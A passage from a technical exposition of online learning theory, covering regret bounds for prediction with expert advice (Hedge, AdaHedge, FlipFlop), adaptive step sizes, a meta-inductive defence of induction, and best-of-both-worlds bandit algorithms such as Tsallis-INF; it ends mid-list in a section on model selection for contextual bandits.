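The two terms come from counting the chances of being misled. The average after 1,001 days is almost the same as after 1,000, so looking again adds little risk. The average becomes largely new only when the number of days has grown several times over. If that takes a fourfold increase, a million days contain about 10 separate looks, and 1,000 quantities give about 10,000 chances. The largest of 10,000 independent normal errors exceeds 4.6 standard deviations about 5 per cent of the time, so she needs a multiplier of roughly 4.6 instead of 1.96. The square of the multiplier grows like the logarithm of the number of chances. That number grows like M × log T, so the square grows like log M + log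 log T.

Extra days therefore add very little to the length of the intervals. Squaring the number of days adds only 0.7 to log log T, while multiplying the number of quantities by 1,000 adds 6.9 to log M. Shihab and Habib's upper bound is looser than the rough count. For a million days, it allows intervals up to 4.3 times as long as the ordinary ones for one quantity, and up to 5.7 times as long for 1,000 quantities.

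Ignoring the problem is far worse. In their simulations, an analyst used the ordinary intervals but looked at the data before choosing what to report and when. With one quantity, the reported interval contained the true value only 30 per cent of the time, and with ten or more it never did.

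## Predicting step by step when every option's loss is seen

So far we have assumed that the data are random. A forecaster who predicts repeatedly can come close to an oracle without that assumption. She has K options, such as 16 weather models. In each of T rounds she sees their predictions, makes her own, and then learns the outcome and therefore every option's loss. The oracle knows in advance which option will have the lowest total loss and uses it throughout. Her regret is her total loss minus the oracle's. The bounds below hold for every possible sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows her method.

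### Averaging probability models

Suppose each of the 16 models gives a probability of rain every day. The logarithmic loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A forecast loses 1 bit if it gave the outcome a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave a quarter, and none if it was certain and correct.

She starts with equal weights on the models and announces the weighted average of their probabilities. After each day she multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to that day's weather, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, so the method is called a Bayesian mixture. Its total loss is never more than 4 bits above that of the best model. Sterkenburg proves this in four steps in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*.

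1. Multiply the probabilities that a model gave to each day's actual weather. The product is the probability it gave to the whole sequence, and minus the logarithm of the product is its total loss.
2. The forecaster's own product is the plain average of the models' products. For example, suppose one model gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, another gives it 0.4, and it rains twice. The models' products are 0.64 and 0.16, with an average of 0.40. She announces 0.6 on the first day and 0.667 on the second, and 0.6 × 0.667 is also 0.40.
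3. An average of 16 products is at least one sixteenth of the largest.
4. Taking logarithms, her total loss is at most the best model's plus log₂ 16, which is 4 bits.

For K models, the limit on the extra loss is log₂ K bits, or ln K in natural units, however long the sequence is. No method can guarantee a limit below 4 bits for every set of 16 models. Suppose each model assigns probability 1 to a different sequence of four coin tosses. Any forecaster's probabilities for the 16 possible sequences add up to 1, so at least one sequence gets no more than 1/16. If that sequence occurs, the forecaster loses at least 4 bits, while the model that predicted it loses nothing.

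She can also start with unequal weights. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows that she then falls behind each model by at most the logarithm of one over that model's starting weight. If she puts half the weight on a favourite and divides the rest equally among the other 15, she is at most 1 bit behind the favourite and 4.9 bits behind any other model.

The guarantee is useful only if the oracle predicts well, and this oracle must use one model for the whole run. In the earlier *Dorian Gray* example, Bayesian averaging was never more than 1 bit behind the better model, but by character 310,000 it was about 40,000 bits behind a forecaster who had changed models at the right moment.

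### Hedge

Many losses are not logarithmic. Suppose each option's loss in a round is some number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster's loss is the weighted average of the options' losses. Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, applies the exponential weighting from earlier in every round. Each option's weight is proportional to

exp(−η × the option's total loss so far).

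The number η is the learning rate. If two options have lost 3 and 5 so far, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 when η is 0.5, and 0.52 and 0.48 when η is 0.047.

The proof of its regret bound in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) builds on the argument for logarithmic loss.

1. Treat exp(−η × loss) as if it were the probability that an option gave to the outcome. Define the mix loss of a round as −1/η times the logarithm of the weighted average of these numbers. By the argument above, the total mix loss is at most the best option's total loss plus (ln K)/η.
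2. Hedge's real loss in a round exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8. This excess is called the mixability gap.
3. Adding up T rounds gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

4. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln K/T), and the bound is then √((T/2) ln K).

For 16 options and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.047 and the regret is at most 118, or about 0.012 per round. With 1,000 options, the bound rises only to 186.

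With logarithmic loss, the real loss equals the mix loss at η = 1, so there is no gap and the regret stays constant. Sterkenburg notes that squared error also allows a constant bound, but absolute error doesn't. For losses like absolute error, regret must grow like √T. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two options loses 1 and which loses 0. Over 10,000 rounds, any forecaster loses 5,000 points on average, while the luckier option loses about 4,960 on average. Every method therefore has an average regret of about 40.

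In 1966 Thomas Cover found a method for this two-option problem whose regret is about 40 on every sequence, which is the best possible guarantee. Hedge's bound for two options is 59. The exact worst case is harder to describe with more options. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that with six or more options, no single fixed rule based on the options' ranking is always best for an opponent.

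### Easy and hard sequences

A simpler method, follow the leader, uses whichever option has the lowest total loss so far. It is Hedge with an infinite learning rate. De Rooij and colleagues show that its regret is at most the number of times the lead changes, so it does very well when one option is steadily better. It does worst when the current leader always loses the next round.

The table compares follow the leader with Hedge tuned for the worst case (η = 0.024) on two loss sequences, each with two options and 10,000 rounds. In the random sequence, the options independently lose 1 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. In the alternating sequence, the first option loses 0.5 at the start, and then the options take turns losing 1.

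| Sequence | Regret of follow the leader | Regret of Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one option better | 1.3 on average | about 30 on average |
| Alternating | about 5,000 | about 29 |

Hedge does worse on the random sequence because it learns slowly. After 100 rounds the better option typically has 20 fewer losses, but Hedge still puts 38 per cent of the weight on the worse one.

A learning rate that starts high and falls over time partly solves the problem. According to *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025), when losses are random, Hedge with a falling rate has regret of order (log K)/gap, where the gap is the difference in average loss between the best option and the next best. Here that is about 3.5, ignoring constants. But this guarantee requires random losses, and the forecaster doesn't know whether the losses are random.

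### Setting the learning rate from the data

De Rooij and colleagues' AdaHedge replaces the worst-case limit of η/8 per round with the mixability gap that actually occurred, which the forecaster can calculate after each round. The learning rate is

η = (ln K) / (total mixability gap so far).

This keeps the two terms in Hedge's bound about equal, and the regret is at most twice the total gap. The gap in a round is small if the weights are concentrated on one option. With η = 1, if one option loses 1 and the other loses 0, the gap is 0.12 when the weights are equal and 0.004 when 99 per cent of the weight is on the option that loses 0. So if one option is clearly better, the total gap stops growing and the learning rate stays high.

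AdaHedge works without advance knowledge of T or the range of the losses. Multiplying every loss by 1,000 leaves its weights unchanged, so the earlier rescaling argument applies. For 16 options and 10,000 rounds, its regret bound is 183 if the best option loses half the rounds, against 118 for Hedge tuned in advance. If the best option loses only 100 rounds, AdaHedge's bound falls to 50. *From Many Models, One* (2025) uses AdaHedge to combine macroeconomic forecasts.

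A few difficult rounds at the start can still leave AdaHedge with too low a learning rate. They lower the rate, which spreads the weights more evenly. More even weights make later gaps larger, which lowers the rate further. AdaHedge may then behave as if the data were hard when follow-the-leader would have almost no regret.

Running Hedge with follow the leader and AdaHedge as its two options doesn't solve this, because combining them can add regret of order √T when both lose about half the rounds, even if each has a regret close to zero. FlipFlop, the second algorithm from de Rooij and colleagues, instead alternates between the two algorithms.

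1. Keep two totals of the mixability gap, one for the rounds spent following the leader and one for the rounds spent on AdaHedge.
2. Start by following the leader. Change to AdaHedge when the leader total exceeds 1.9 times the AdaHedge total.
3. Change back when the AdaHedge total exceeds 1.24 times the leader total, and continue in this way.

The two totals always stay within a constant factor of each other, so regret can't grow large in one mode while the other does well. FlipFlop's regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow the leader, plus 4.64. It is also at most 5.64 times half the main term of AdaHedge's bound, plus terms that don't grow with T. For the random sequence in the table above, the first bound limits FlipFlop's average regret to about 12. In the worst case with two options and 10,000 rounds, the second bound is about 273, far above Hedge's 59.

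De Rooij and colleagues tested the algorithms on four artificial sequences with two options and 1,000 rounds.

| Sequence | Follow the leader | AdaHedge | FlipFlop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead changes every round | regret about 500 | regret grows slowly | somewhat worse than AdaHedge |
| One option stays 1 or 2 losses ahead | regret 0.5 | close to the worst-case bound | regret stops growing |
| The lead grows slowly to 16 | very small regret | substantial, still growing | very small regret |
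| The lead grows to 64 | very small regret | regret stops growing | very small regret |

FlipFlop is the only one of the three that does acceptably in every row. But the sequences were built to bring out differences between the algorithms, so they don't show how often AdaHedge's problem occurs in real data. FlipFlop's extra constant factor also appears in the simulations, so it isn't only a result of loose proofs.

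### Later methods with the same aim

*The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* (Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu, 2024) shows that changing methods once is enough. Its algorithm follows the leader until the regret so far reaches the worst-case bound of a safer method, then discards all earlier losses and uses the safer method for the remaining rounds. This works because the regret of follow the leader never falls, and the forecaster can calculate it as she goes.

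The same reasoning applies to a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. If she rents skis until she has spent the price of a pair, and then buys them, she pays at most twice what she would have paid had she known the season's length. For 10,000 rounds with two opposite options, Cover's method has a regret of 40. The algorithm follows the leader until its regret reaches 40 and then switches to Cover's method, so its total regret is at most 81. If following the leader throughout gives a regret of 1.3, the algorithm never switches. Choosing the threshold at random lowers the factor from 2 to 1.58.

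Not knowing which method is better unavoidably adds some regret. When a fair coin decides each round, every forecaster has an average regret of about 40. An oracle that picked the smaller of 40 and follow the leader's regret on each sequence would average only about 28. So in the limit of many rounds, every method has a regret at least 1.43 times the oracle's on some sequence.

Other work drops the assumption that losses have a known or moderate range. AdaHedge's bound for 16 options includes a term of 16.8 times the largest range of losses in any round. One loss of 50 in 10,000 rounds adds only 0.25 to the average squared loss, but it makes that term 840. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) remove the term in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*. Their worst-case bound is of order √(θT log K), where θ is the unknown limit on the average squared loss. With θ = 1 and the same number of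 options and rounds, that expression is about 167. Their algorithms also have much smaller regret when the losses are random and one option is better.

*Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) allows losses so erratic that their average square may be infinite. It assumes only a bound on the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1, the best possible regret for 10,000 rounds and 16 options is of order 650. The paper's algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible regret for each ε, without being given ε or the bound.

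### Unknown constants in convex optimisation

Often the options form a continuum. For example, the forecaster may choose the coefficients of a prediction formula, and each round's loss is a convex function of them, meaning that its graph never curves downward. Gradient descent takes a step against the slope (the gradient) of each round's loss. With a fixed step size η, its regret compared with any point at distance D from the start is at most

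D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where G is the largest gradient. The best step size is D/(G√T), which gives a bound of DG√T. If D and G are 1 and T is 10,000, the step size is 0.01 and the bound is 100. With a step size ten times too large or too small, the bound is 505, and with one a hundred times too large or too small it is about 5,000.

If the forecaster knows D but not G, she can set her step size to D divided by the square root of the sum of the squared gradients so far. When all gradients are 1,000 times larger, the step size is 1,000 times smaller, so she makes the same moves. Shihab and Habib use methods of this kind to show that on a bounded set, not knowing the gradient scale worsens the guarantee by only a constant factor.

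Not knowing the distance weakens the guarantees more. Online bounds also apply to the random samples that Carmon and Hinder study, because the average of the forecaster's points has an expected excess loss of at most her regret divided by T. As noted earlier, the increase in average error there grows like √(log ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the distance is uncertain.

The logarithm arises because a rare mistake can be enormous. Suppose the best point is either within 1 unit of the start or a million units away, and each sample favors one of these, with a slight majority favoring the truth. If the learner wrongly goes a million units away, her error is about a million times what the oracle would accept. To keep her average error near the oracle's, she can make this mistake only about once in a million runs, so she must go far only when the count for the far point is at least about 4.8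 standard deviations above an even split. If the best point really is far away and the expected count is 4.8 standard deviations above even, she stays near the start half the time, and her average error is several times the oracle's.

A user who cares about the median run can ignore one-in-a-million mistakes but must still estimate the rough scale of the distance from noisy samples. If ρ is a million, there are about ln ρ, or 14, candidate scales, and having to tell them apart increases the error by a factor of order √(log 14), or about 1.6. Carmon and Hinder prove this lower bound for methods that use one gradient from each sample.

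The cost is much higher if the gradient scale is also uncertain by a factor ℓ, because of the rare samples mentioned earlier. Suppose one sample in 10,000, on average, has a very steep slope back toward the start, and all the others slope toward a distant point. With 10,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none is steep. The data then look the same as data from a problem with no steep samples, where the distant point is the right answer.

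The table gives the smallest possible penalty for adapting, up to constant factors, when each unknown is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and there are 10,000 samples.

| What she doesn't know | How the cost grows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scale | constant | 1 |
| Distance, judged by median error | at least √(log log ρ) | 1.4 |
| Distance, judged by average error | √(log ρ) | 2.6 |
| Both, if every gradient has a limit | smaller of ρ and ℓ, divided by √T | 10 |
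| Both, if only the average squared gradient has a limit | smaller of ρ and ℓ, up to √T | 100 |

Noise causes much of this overhead. Carmon and Hinder point out that for smooth functions with exact gradients, trying several sizes for each step is enough to find a good one, and the overhead vanishes as the number of steps grows.

### A defence of induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses regret bounds to address David Hume's problem of induction. The problem is that we justify expecting the future to resemble the past by noting that this expectation has worked before, which assumes the principle we are trying to justify. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach replied that induction will succeed if any method does. But he defined success as finding the long-run frequency of events, and a clairvoyant might predict events perfectly even if they had no stable frequency.

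Schurz applies induction to prediction methods themselves, and calls this meta-induction. Its simplest form is follow the leader, which *In Search for Optimal Methods* calls imitate-the-best. To avoid the failures of follow the leader, Schurz uses weighted averages like Hedge's. Sterkenburg reconstructs Schurz's argument in two steps.

1. Whatever happens, a forecaster who weights the available methods by their past success does nearly as well as the best of them. If there is a clairvoyant among them, she will come to rely on the clairvoyant. This is a theorem, and it doesn't assume that nature is uniform.
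2. So far, scientific prediction has been more successful than its rivals. The forecaster should therefore now rely mostly on science.

Sterkenburg considers this argument remarkably close to a real justification of induction, but raises several difficulties. One is that the other methods together may still outvote the one with the largest weight. Under logarithmic loss, each extra bit of total loss halves a method's weight. If science has 15 rivals, it has only 35 per cent of the weight when each is 3 bits behind, and 99 per cent when each is 10 bits behind. The argument therefore works only if science is far ahead, which is a strong factual claim.

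Another difficulty is that the argument justifies following science only for now, because a rival could start to do better tomorrow. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds with a method meant to justify general conclusions as well as the next prediction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that a justification for meta-induction doesn't carry over to ordinary induction.

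Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the guarantee must hold even when people keep proposing new methods. Defenders of meta-induction reply that it does, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Hedge's bound suggests why, if we ignore that new methods have no early record. With K methods, the average excess loss per round over T rounds is at most √((ln K)/(2T)), which after 10,000 rounds is 0.012 for 16 methods and 0.026 for a million. If the number of methods doubled every round, the bound would stay at about 0.59 per round, which is worse than the 0.5 guaranteed under absolute loss by always predicting a probability of one half.

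## Learning by trial when losses may be random or adversarial

The forecaster who predicted step by step learned every option's loss after each round, but often a learner sees only the loss of the option she chose. For example, a website that shows each visitor one of two headlines never finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on the other. With this bandit feedback, the learner has to keep trying options that look worse to find out whether they really are.

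A learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. In the random regime, each option's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the adversarial regime, an opponent can set the losses in any way. Regret here is the learner's average total loss minus that of the single option with the lowest average total.

In the random regime, let Δ be the gap in average loss between an inferior option and the best one. To be almost certain which is better, the learner has to try the inferior option on the order of (log T)/Δ² times, and each try adds Δ to her regret on average. The best possible regret is therefore of order (log T)/Δ for each inferior option. Against an adversary, it is of order √(KT). With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, these are about 140 and 1,400, ignoring constants. The learner wants one method that comes close to the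 best possible regret in either regime.

### How methods for random losses fail

UCB1, a standard method for random losses, chooses the option with the lowest plausible average loss, given the option's past losses and how often the learner has tried it. The choice is deterministic, so with two options an adversary can predict it each round and give the chosen option a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After a million rounds the learner has lost 1,000,000. The two options' losses also add up to 1,000,000, so always choosing the better one would have lost at most 500,000, and the learner's regret is at least 500,000.

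Exp3, which runs Hedge on estimated losses, keeps a learner's regret low when an adversary chooses the losses. But Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) point out in *The best of both worlds* that the original version has regret of order √T even when the losses are random.

Methods for random losses can also fail when the losses aren't chosen to defeat them. In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) simulated options whose average losses were 1 − Δ for the best and 1 for the rest in some periods, and 0 for the best and Δ for the rest in others. The same option had the lowest average loss by Δ in every round, but regret still grew almost in proportion to T for UCB1 and for Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability, given the data, that it is the best.

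These methods go wrong because they compare average losses from different periods. Suppose the better option always loses 0.1 less than the worse one. In a bad period, the learner tries the better option 900 times, with an average loss of 0.9, and the worse one 100 times, with an average loss of 1. Losses then fall to 0 and 0.1. After she tries the worse option another 100 times, its average is 0.55, while the better option's is still 0.9 because she hasn't tried it since the bad period.

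### Testing whether the losses are random

Bubeck and Slivkins proposed the first method with good guarantees for both random and adversarial losses. It starts by assuming that the losses are random and drops that assumption if the data contradict it. For two options, a simplified version works as follows.

1. Choose each option with probability one half until their estimated averages differ by at least 24C/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far and C is of order log T.
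2. After that, mostly choose the better-looking option. If step 1 took τ rounds, choose the other with probability τ/(2t).
3. After every round, check that the gap between the options is still about what it was at the end of step 1, and that two different estimates of each option's average loss agree.
4. If a check fails, change to a version of Exp3 for the rest of the run.

The first estimate in step 3 is the plain average of the losses she has seen. The second is an average over all rounds, in which she divides each loss she sees by the probability with which she chose that option and counts zero when she didn't choose it. If she chooses an option one time in ten and its loss is 0.5, she records 5 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5. When losses are random, both estimates converge to the same number. If an adversary changes the losses over time, the two can diverge,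 because the plain average gives most weight to the periods in which she tried the option often.

The full method's regret is of order √T against an adversary and (log T)²/Δ on random losses, ignoring further logarithmic factors and the dependence on K. Bubeck and Slivkins call it a proof of concept, and its constants are large. If C were ln T, which is 13.8 for a million rounds, step 1 would last about 11 million rounds with a gap of 0.1. In a run of a million rounds, the learner would therefore choose at random throughout and have a regret of 50,000.

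Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, reduced the regret on random losses to order (log T)/Δ, while keeping it at order √(T log T) against an adversary. To keep regret this low on random losses, the learner can try a rejected option only rarely, so each test of whether that option has changed is often wrong. The learner therefore switches to the adversarial method only after on the order of log T failed tests.

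Zimmert and Seldin note that methods of this type require the learner to know T in advance and can't reverse the switch to the adversarial method. A temporary disturbance can therefore commit the learner to that method for good. Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, add that such methods usually lack near-optimal guarantees for random losses with some corruption.

### A rule that needs no test

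Zimmert and Seldin's own method, Tsallis-INF, uses one rule throughout. The learner keeps a running total Lᵢ of each option's estimated losses, using the second estimate above. In round t she chooses option i with probability

pᵢ = t/(Lᵢ − x)²,

where x is the number below all the totals that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule comes from choosing probabilities that make the estimated loss small while keeping them spread out, as measured by a quantity called Tsallis entropy.

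Suppose the totals of two options differ by 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, which is the average difference for a gap of 0.1. The rule then chooses the worse option with a probability of about 1 in 120. Hedge with a learning rate of 0.01 would choose it with a probability of 1 in 22,000.

When t is large, the probability of trying the worse option is about 1/(Δ²t). Adding this up over T rounds gives about (ln T)/Δ² tries of the worse option and an extra loss of about (ln T)/Δ, which is the best possible order. Zimmert and Seldin use this calculation only as a guide, because if the learner tries an option with probability 1/(Δ²t), the standard deviation of its estimated total loss is about as large as the difference she is trying to detect. Their proof avoids estimating the gap Δ.

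### The self-bounding argument

With two options, let p be the average probability that she chooses the inferior one in round t. The proof starts from an inequality that holds in both regimes:

regret ≤ B × (sum over all rounds of √(p/t)).

This inequality leaves out some smaller terms. The constant B equals 1.25 for a version of the method with less noisy loss estimates. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) shows that any method satisfying such an inequality has good guarantees in both regimes.

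Against an adversary, we need only the fact that p is at most 1. Each term is at most 1/√t, and the terms add up to at most 2√T, so the regret is at most 2B√T, or 2,500 for a million rounds. With K options, the bound is 2B√((K − 1)T).

For random losses, the proof takes four steps.

1. Each choice of the inferior option costs Δ on average, so the regret equals the sum of Δp over all rounds.
2. Write the regret as twice itself minus itself. Apply the starting inequality to the first part and step 1 to the second:

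   regret ≤ sum over all rounds of (2B√(p/t) − Δp).

3. The positive term grows like √p and the negative one like p, so for large p the negative term wins. Whatever p is, the difference is at most B²/(Δt).
4. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most ln T + 1, so

   regret ≤ B²(ln T + 1)/Δ.

For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 230. The learner doesn't need to know Δ, which appears only in the proof. The argument is called self-bounding because the regret limits how often she can choose the worse option. If she chose it often enough for the regret to reach order √T, then by step 1 the regret would be larger than the starting inequality allows.

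The smaller terms matter at this sample size. With all of them included, Masoudian and Seldin's bounds for the example are about 2,900 against an adversary and 960 on random losses. About 770 of the 960 comes from a term that doesn't depend on the gap. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a simpler theorem with much larger constants. Its bounds here are 32,000 and 38,000 respectively, so they wouldn't show that the learner benefits from random losses.

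As T grows, the main term of the regret bound for random losses is within a factor of 2 of the best possible when the options' average losses are close to one half and the gaps between them are small. Zimmert and Seldin leave open whether some such factor is unavoidable for a method that also protects against an adversary. In their simulations of up to 10 million rounds, Thompson sampling did best on purely random losses, Tsallis-INF was close behind, and UCB1 was far worse. When the losses of all the options rose and fell together, Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. The proof covers this case too, since step 1 only needs the gaps to stay constant.

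The proof assumes a single best option because step 3 needs a positive gap for every other option. The method probably doesn't need this assumption, since the regret fell when Zimmert and Seldin added more options tied for best to a simulation.

### Random losses with some corruption

Many real cases lie between the random and adversarial regimes. For example, most of a website's visitors may be genuine, while a competitor's software generates some of the clicks. The total corruption, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's loss in that round. With a thousand false clicks, C is at most 1,000.

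Corruption changes step 1 of the proof. It can alter the total difference between two options by at most 2C, so the regret is now at least the sum of Δp minus 2C. Repeating the argument with only a fraction λ of the regret subtracted in step 2 gives

regret ≤ B²(ln T + 1)/(λΔ) + 2λC

for any λ between 0 and 1. Since λ appears only in the proof, we can pick whichever value gives the smallest bound, and the learner doesn't need to know C. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the results are as follows, again without the smaller terms.

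| Corruption C | Best λ | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 230 |
| 100 | 1 | 430 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 1,360 |
| 10,000 | not needed | 2,500 (the adversarial bound is lower) |

Once C is large, the bound grows like √C until it reaches the adversarial bound. An earlier guarantee, from 2019, grew in proportion to K × C. Masoudian and Seldin tightened the bound further for high corruption. At C = 10,000, their analysis replaces the factor ln T, which is 13.8, with about 2.3.

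The total C can overstate the harm when the corruption is spread thinly. Yevgeny Seldin and Aleksandrs Slivkins studied an adversary who may change a fraction Δ/4 of the observations, which is 25,000 out of a million in the example. These changes can halve the gap but not remove it, so the best option is still easy to identify, and their method keeps logarithmic regret. For Tsallis-INF, the argument above gives only the adversarial bound of 2,500, and Zimmert and Seldin could not prove a better one.

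### An adversary that reacts

The guarantees so far compare the learner with the option that is best on average over many runs. If the adversary reacts to her choices, the best option can differ from run to run. A stricter measure compares her in each run with the option that did best in that run, and averages the differences. Auer and Chiang prove that a learner with regret of order log T on random losses can't have regret of order √T by this measure against such an adversary.

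1. Start with random losses. One option always loses 0.5, and the other loses 0.625 on average. Divide the run into phases, each three times as long as the one before.
2. The learner can try the second option only on the order of log T times in total. The number of phases is also of order log T, so in some phase she tries it only a handful of times on average.
3. In that phase, the adversary lowers the second option's average loss to 0.375. With so few tries, she may well not notice.
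4. If she doesn't notice, the adversary leaves the change in place. If she starts trying the option more often, the adversary raises its loss again, so she gains almost nothing from noticing.

Suppose the phase lasts 300,000 rounds. If she misses the change, she falls 37,500 behind the second option during the phase. Her lead from the earlier rounds offsets at most half of that, so her regret is still about 19,000. If this happens in one run in five, it adds about 3,800 to her average regret. Her average regret can grow almost in proportion to T.

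This doesn't contradict the guarantees for Tsallis-INF. If the adversary left the change in place in step 4, a learner who noticed it would do better than either option alone. Under the weaker measure, such gains can offset the large losses in other runs.

The impossibility applies to any regret on random losses that grows more slowly than (log T)². Bubeck and Slivkins's method, whose regret on random losses is of order (log T)², achieves order √T on the stricter measure, apart from logarithmic factors. But this protection greatly increases the regret on random losses. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, (ln T)²/Δ is about 1,900, compared with 140 for (ln T)/Δ. This exceeds even the 1,400 for the adversarial regime, so the learner gains nothing from random losses unless the gap is larger or the run longer.

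### Naming the best option

Sometimes only the final choice matters, as when a company tests 100 advertisements for a month to find the best one, whatever the test costs. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Best of both worlds* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2018) that no learner can be optimal at this task for both random and adversarial losses. In 2026 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues posted a version with computer-checked proofs of its main results.

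Against an adversary, the learner can do no better, up to constants, than to choose among the options at random with equal probability throughout. Suppose she rarely tries one of the inferior options in the first half of the test. The adversary can then set the losses in the second half so that this option finishes almost level with the leader. Whether it finishes just ahead or just behind depends on its losses in the first half, and she saw too few of those to tell reliably which option is better.

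With random losses, she can stop trying options that are clearly bad. Suppose the second-best advertisement is worse than the best by 0.1, and the other 98 are worse by 0.5. The number of rounds she needs is roughly proportional to 100/0.1² = 10,000 if she tries all 100 equally, and to 100/0.5² = 400 if she uses a good method for random losses. A learner who wants protection against an adversary has to give up some of this 25-fold reduction in certain random problems. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a method that does as well on random losses as any learner with that protection can, up to logarithmic factors.

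Adaptation therefore worsens performance much more here than it does for regret, where Tsallis-INF stays within a constant factor of the best possible whether losses are random or adversarial.

### Linear, heavy-tailed and delayed losses

In a linear bandit, each option has a list of d features, and its average loss is a weighted sum of them. If this model is right, trying one option also tells the learner about the others. On random losses, the best possible regret is about c* log T, where c* reflects the least regret needed to gather enough information to rule out every inferior option. The constant c* can be far smaller than 1/Δ. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives the first method that comes within a factor of order log K of c* log T without testing whether the losses are random or adversarial. Its regret against an adversary is of order √(dT log K).

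Zhao and Tan also show that the advantage of a small c* doesn't extend to corruption. In some problems c* stays bounded however small the gap Δ is, but if the corruption C is large enough and the run is long enough, every method has regret of at least order √(C/Δ), or order √T if that is smaller. If c* is 1, the gap is 0.01 and C is 100, regret over a million rounds is of order 14 without corruption and 100 with it, ignoring constants.

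Zhao and colleagues extend the approach to losses with occasional extreme values. If the learner knows only that the absolute loss raised to the power 1.5 averages at most 1, then in the example with two options and a gap of 0.1, the best possible regret rises from order 140 to order 1,400 on random losses, and from order 1,400 to about 12,600 against an adversary. Their method attains both orders. They also give the first method for linear bandits that handles both random and adversarial losses of this kind.

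Delayed results can add much more regret when losses are adversarial than when they are random. If every result arrives 1,000 rounds late, the extra regret over a million rounds is of order 50 on random losses with two options and a gap of 0.1, but of order 32,000 against an adversary. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that matches the best possible regret in both regimes up to logarithmic factors. Like Auer and Chiang's method, it tests whether losses are random or adversarial. The learner halves her chance of trying a rejected option after each uneventful phase, and doubles it when the option does better than its earlier record. The earlier methods without a test had larger regret, so testing still helps in some problems.

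Slow communication can also be treated as delayed feedback. In *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026) consider several learners who each see only local losses but want to minimise the average loss across the network. Each learner keeps her action probabilities fixed for a block of rounds while messages spread between neighbours, so the group's losses reach her one block late. Any method that handles delay under both random and adversarial losses therefore also works for the network.

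For more complicated choices, the guarantees on random losses are weaker. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Li, Aleksić and colleagues, 2025) studies a website that picks several items at once for each visitor, using information about the visitor. The algorithms' regret is of order √T against an adversary, apart from logarithmic factors, and (log T)³ on random losses. With the other factors left out, (log T)³ is smaller than √T only after about 25 million rounds.

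## Learning by trial when the right model class is unknown

The learner in the last section looked for the single best option overall, but the best option often depends on the case. A website might do better with one headline for visitors on phones and another for visitors on computers. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the case, called the context, chooses one of K options, and then sees only that option's loss. A policy is a rule that picks an option for every context. We now measure her regret against the best policy in some class instead of the best single option.

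A larger class may contain a better policy but is harder to search. Exp4, a version of Exp3 for policies, has regret of order √(KT log N) for a class of N policies. With two options and a million rounds, this expression is about 3,000 for 100 policies and 14,000 for 3 × 10⁴³ policies.

Suppose a learner has a sequence of policy classes, each containing the one before. The oracle knows the smallest class that contains the best policy and searches only that one. With full feedback, the learner can do almost as well without knowing which class that is. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, give a regret bound over T rounds of order √(T(log Nₘ + log m)) that holds for every class m at once, where Nₘ is the number of policies in class m. For the tenth class, log m adds only 2.3 to log Nₘ. One way to come close to the oracle is to run a separate algorithm for each class and combine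 them with Hedge. This works because every algorithm can update in every round, whichever one the learner follows.

With bandit feedback, a learner can find out whether a larger class is better only by trying options that the small-class oracle never needs. If the small class was enough, those tries were wasted. Tor Lattimore proved the simplest result of this kind in 2015, for bandits without contexts. With K options and T rounds, a learner who guarantees regret of order √T against one favourite option must have regret of order K√T against some other option. For 100 options and a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants, while a learner with no favourite has regret of order 10,000.

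### A cheap test for linear models

Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2019), in *Model selection for contextual bandits*, found a case in which the learner can check the larger classes with relatively little data. The average loss is a weighted sum of features of the context and the option. Only the first d features in a fixed order matter, but the learner doesn't know d. An oracle that knows d has regret of order √(dT). Their method has four steps.

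1. Start with the shortest list of features and run a bandit method for that class.
2. In a small and shrinking share of rounds, choose an option at random.
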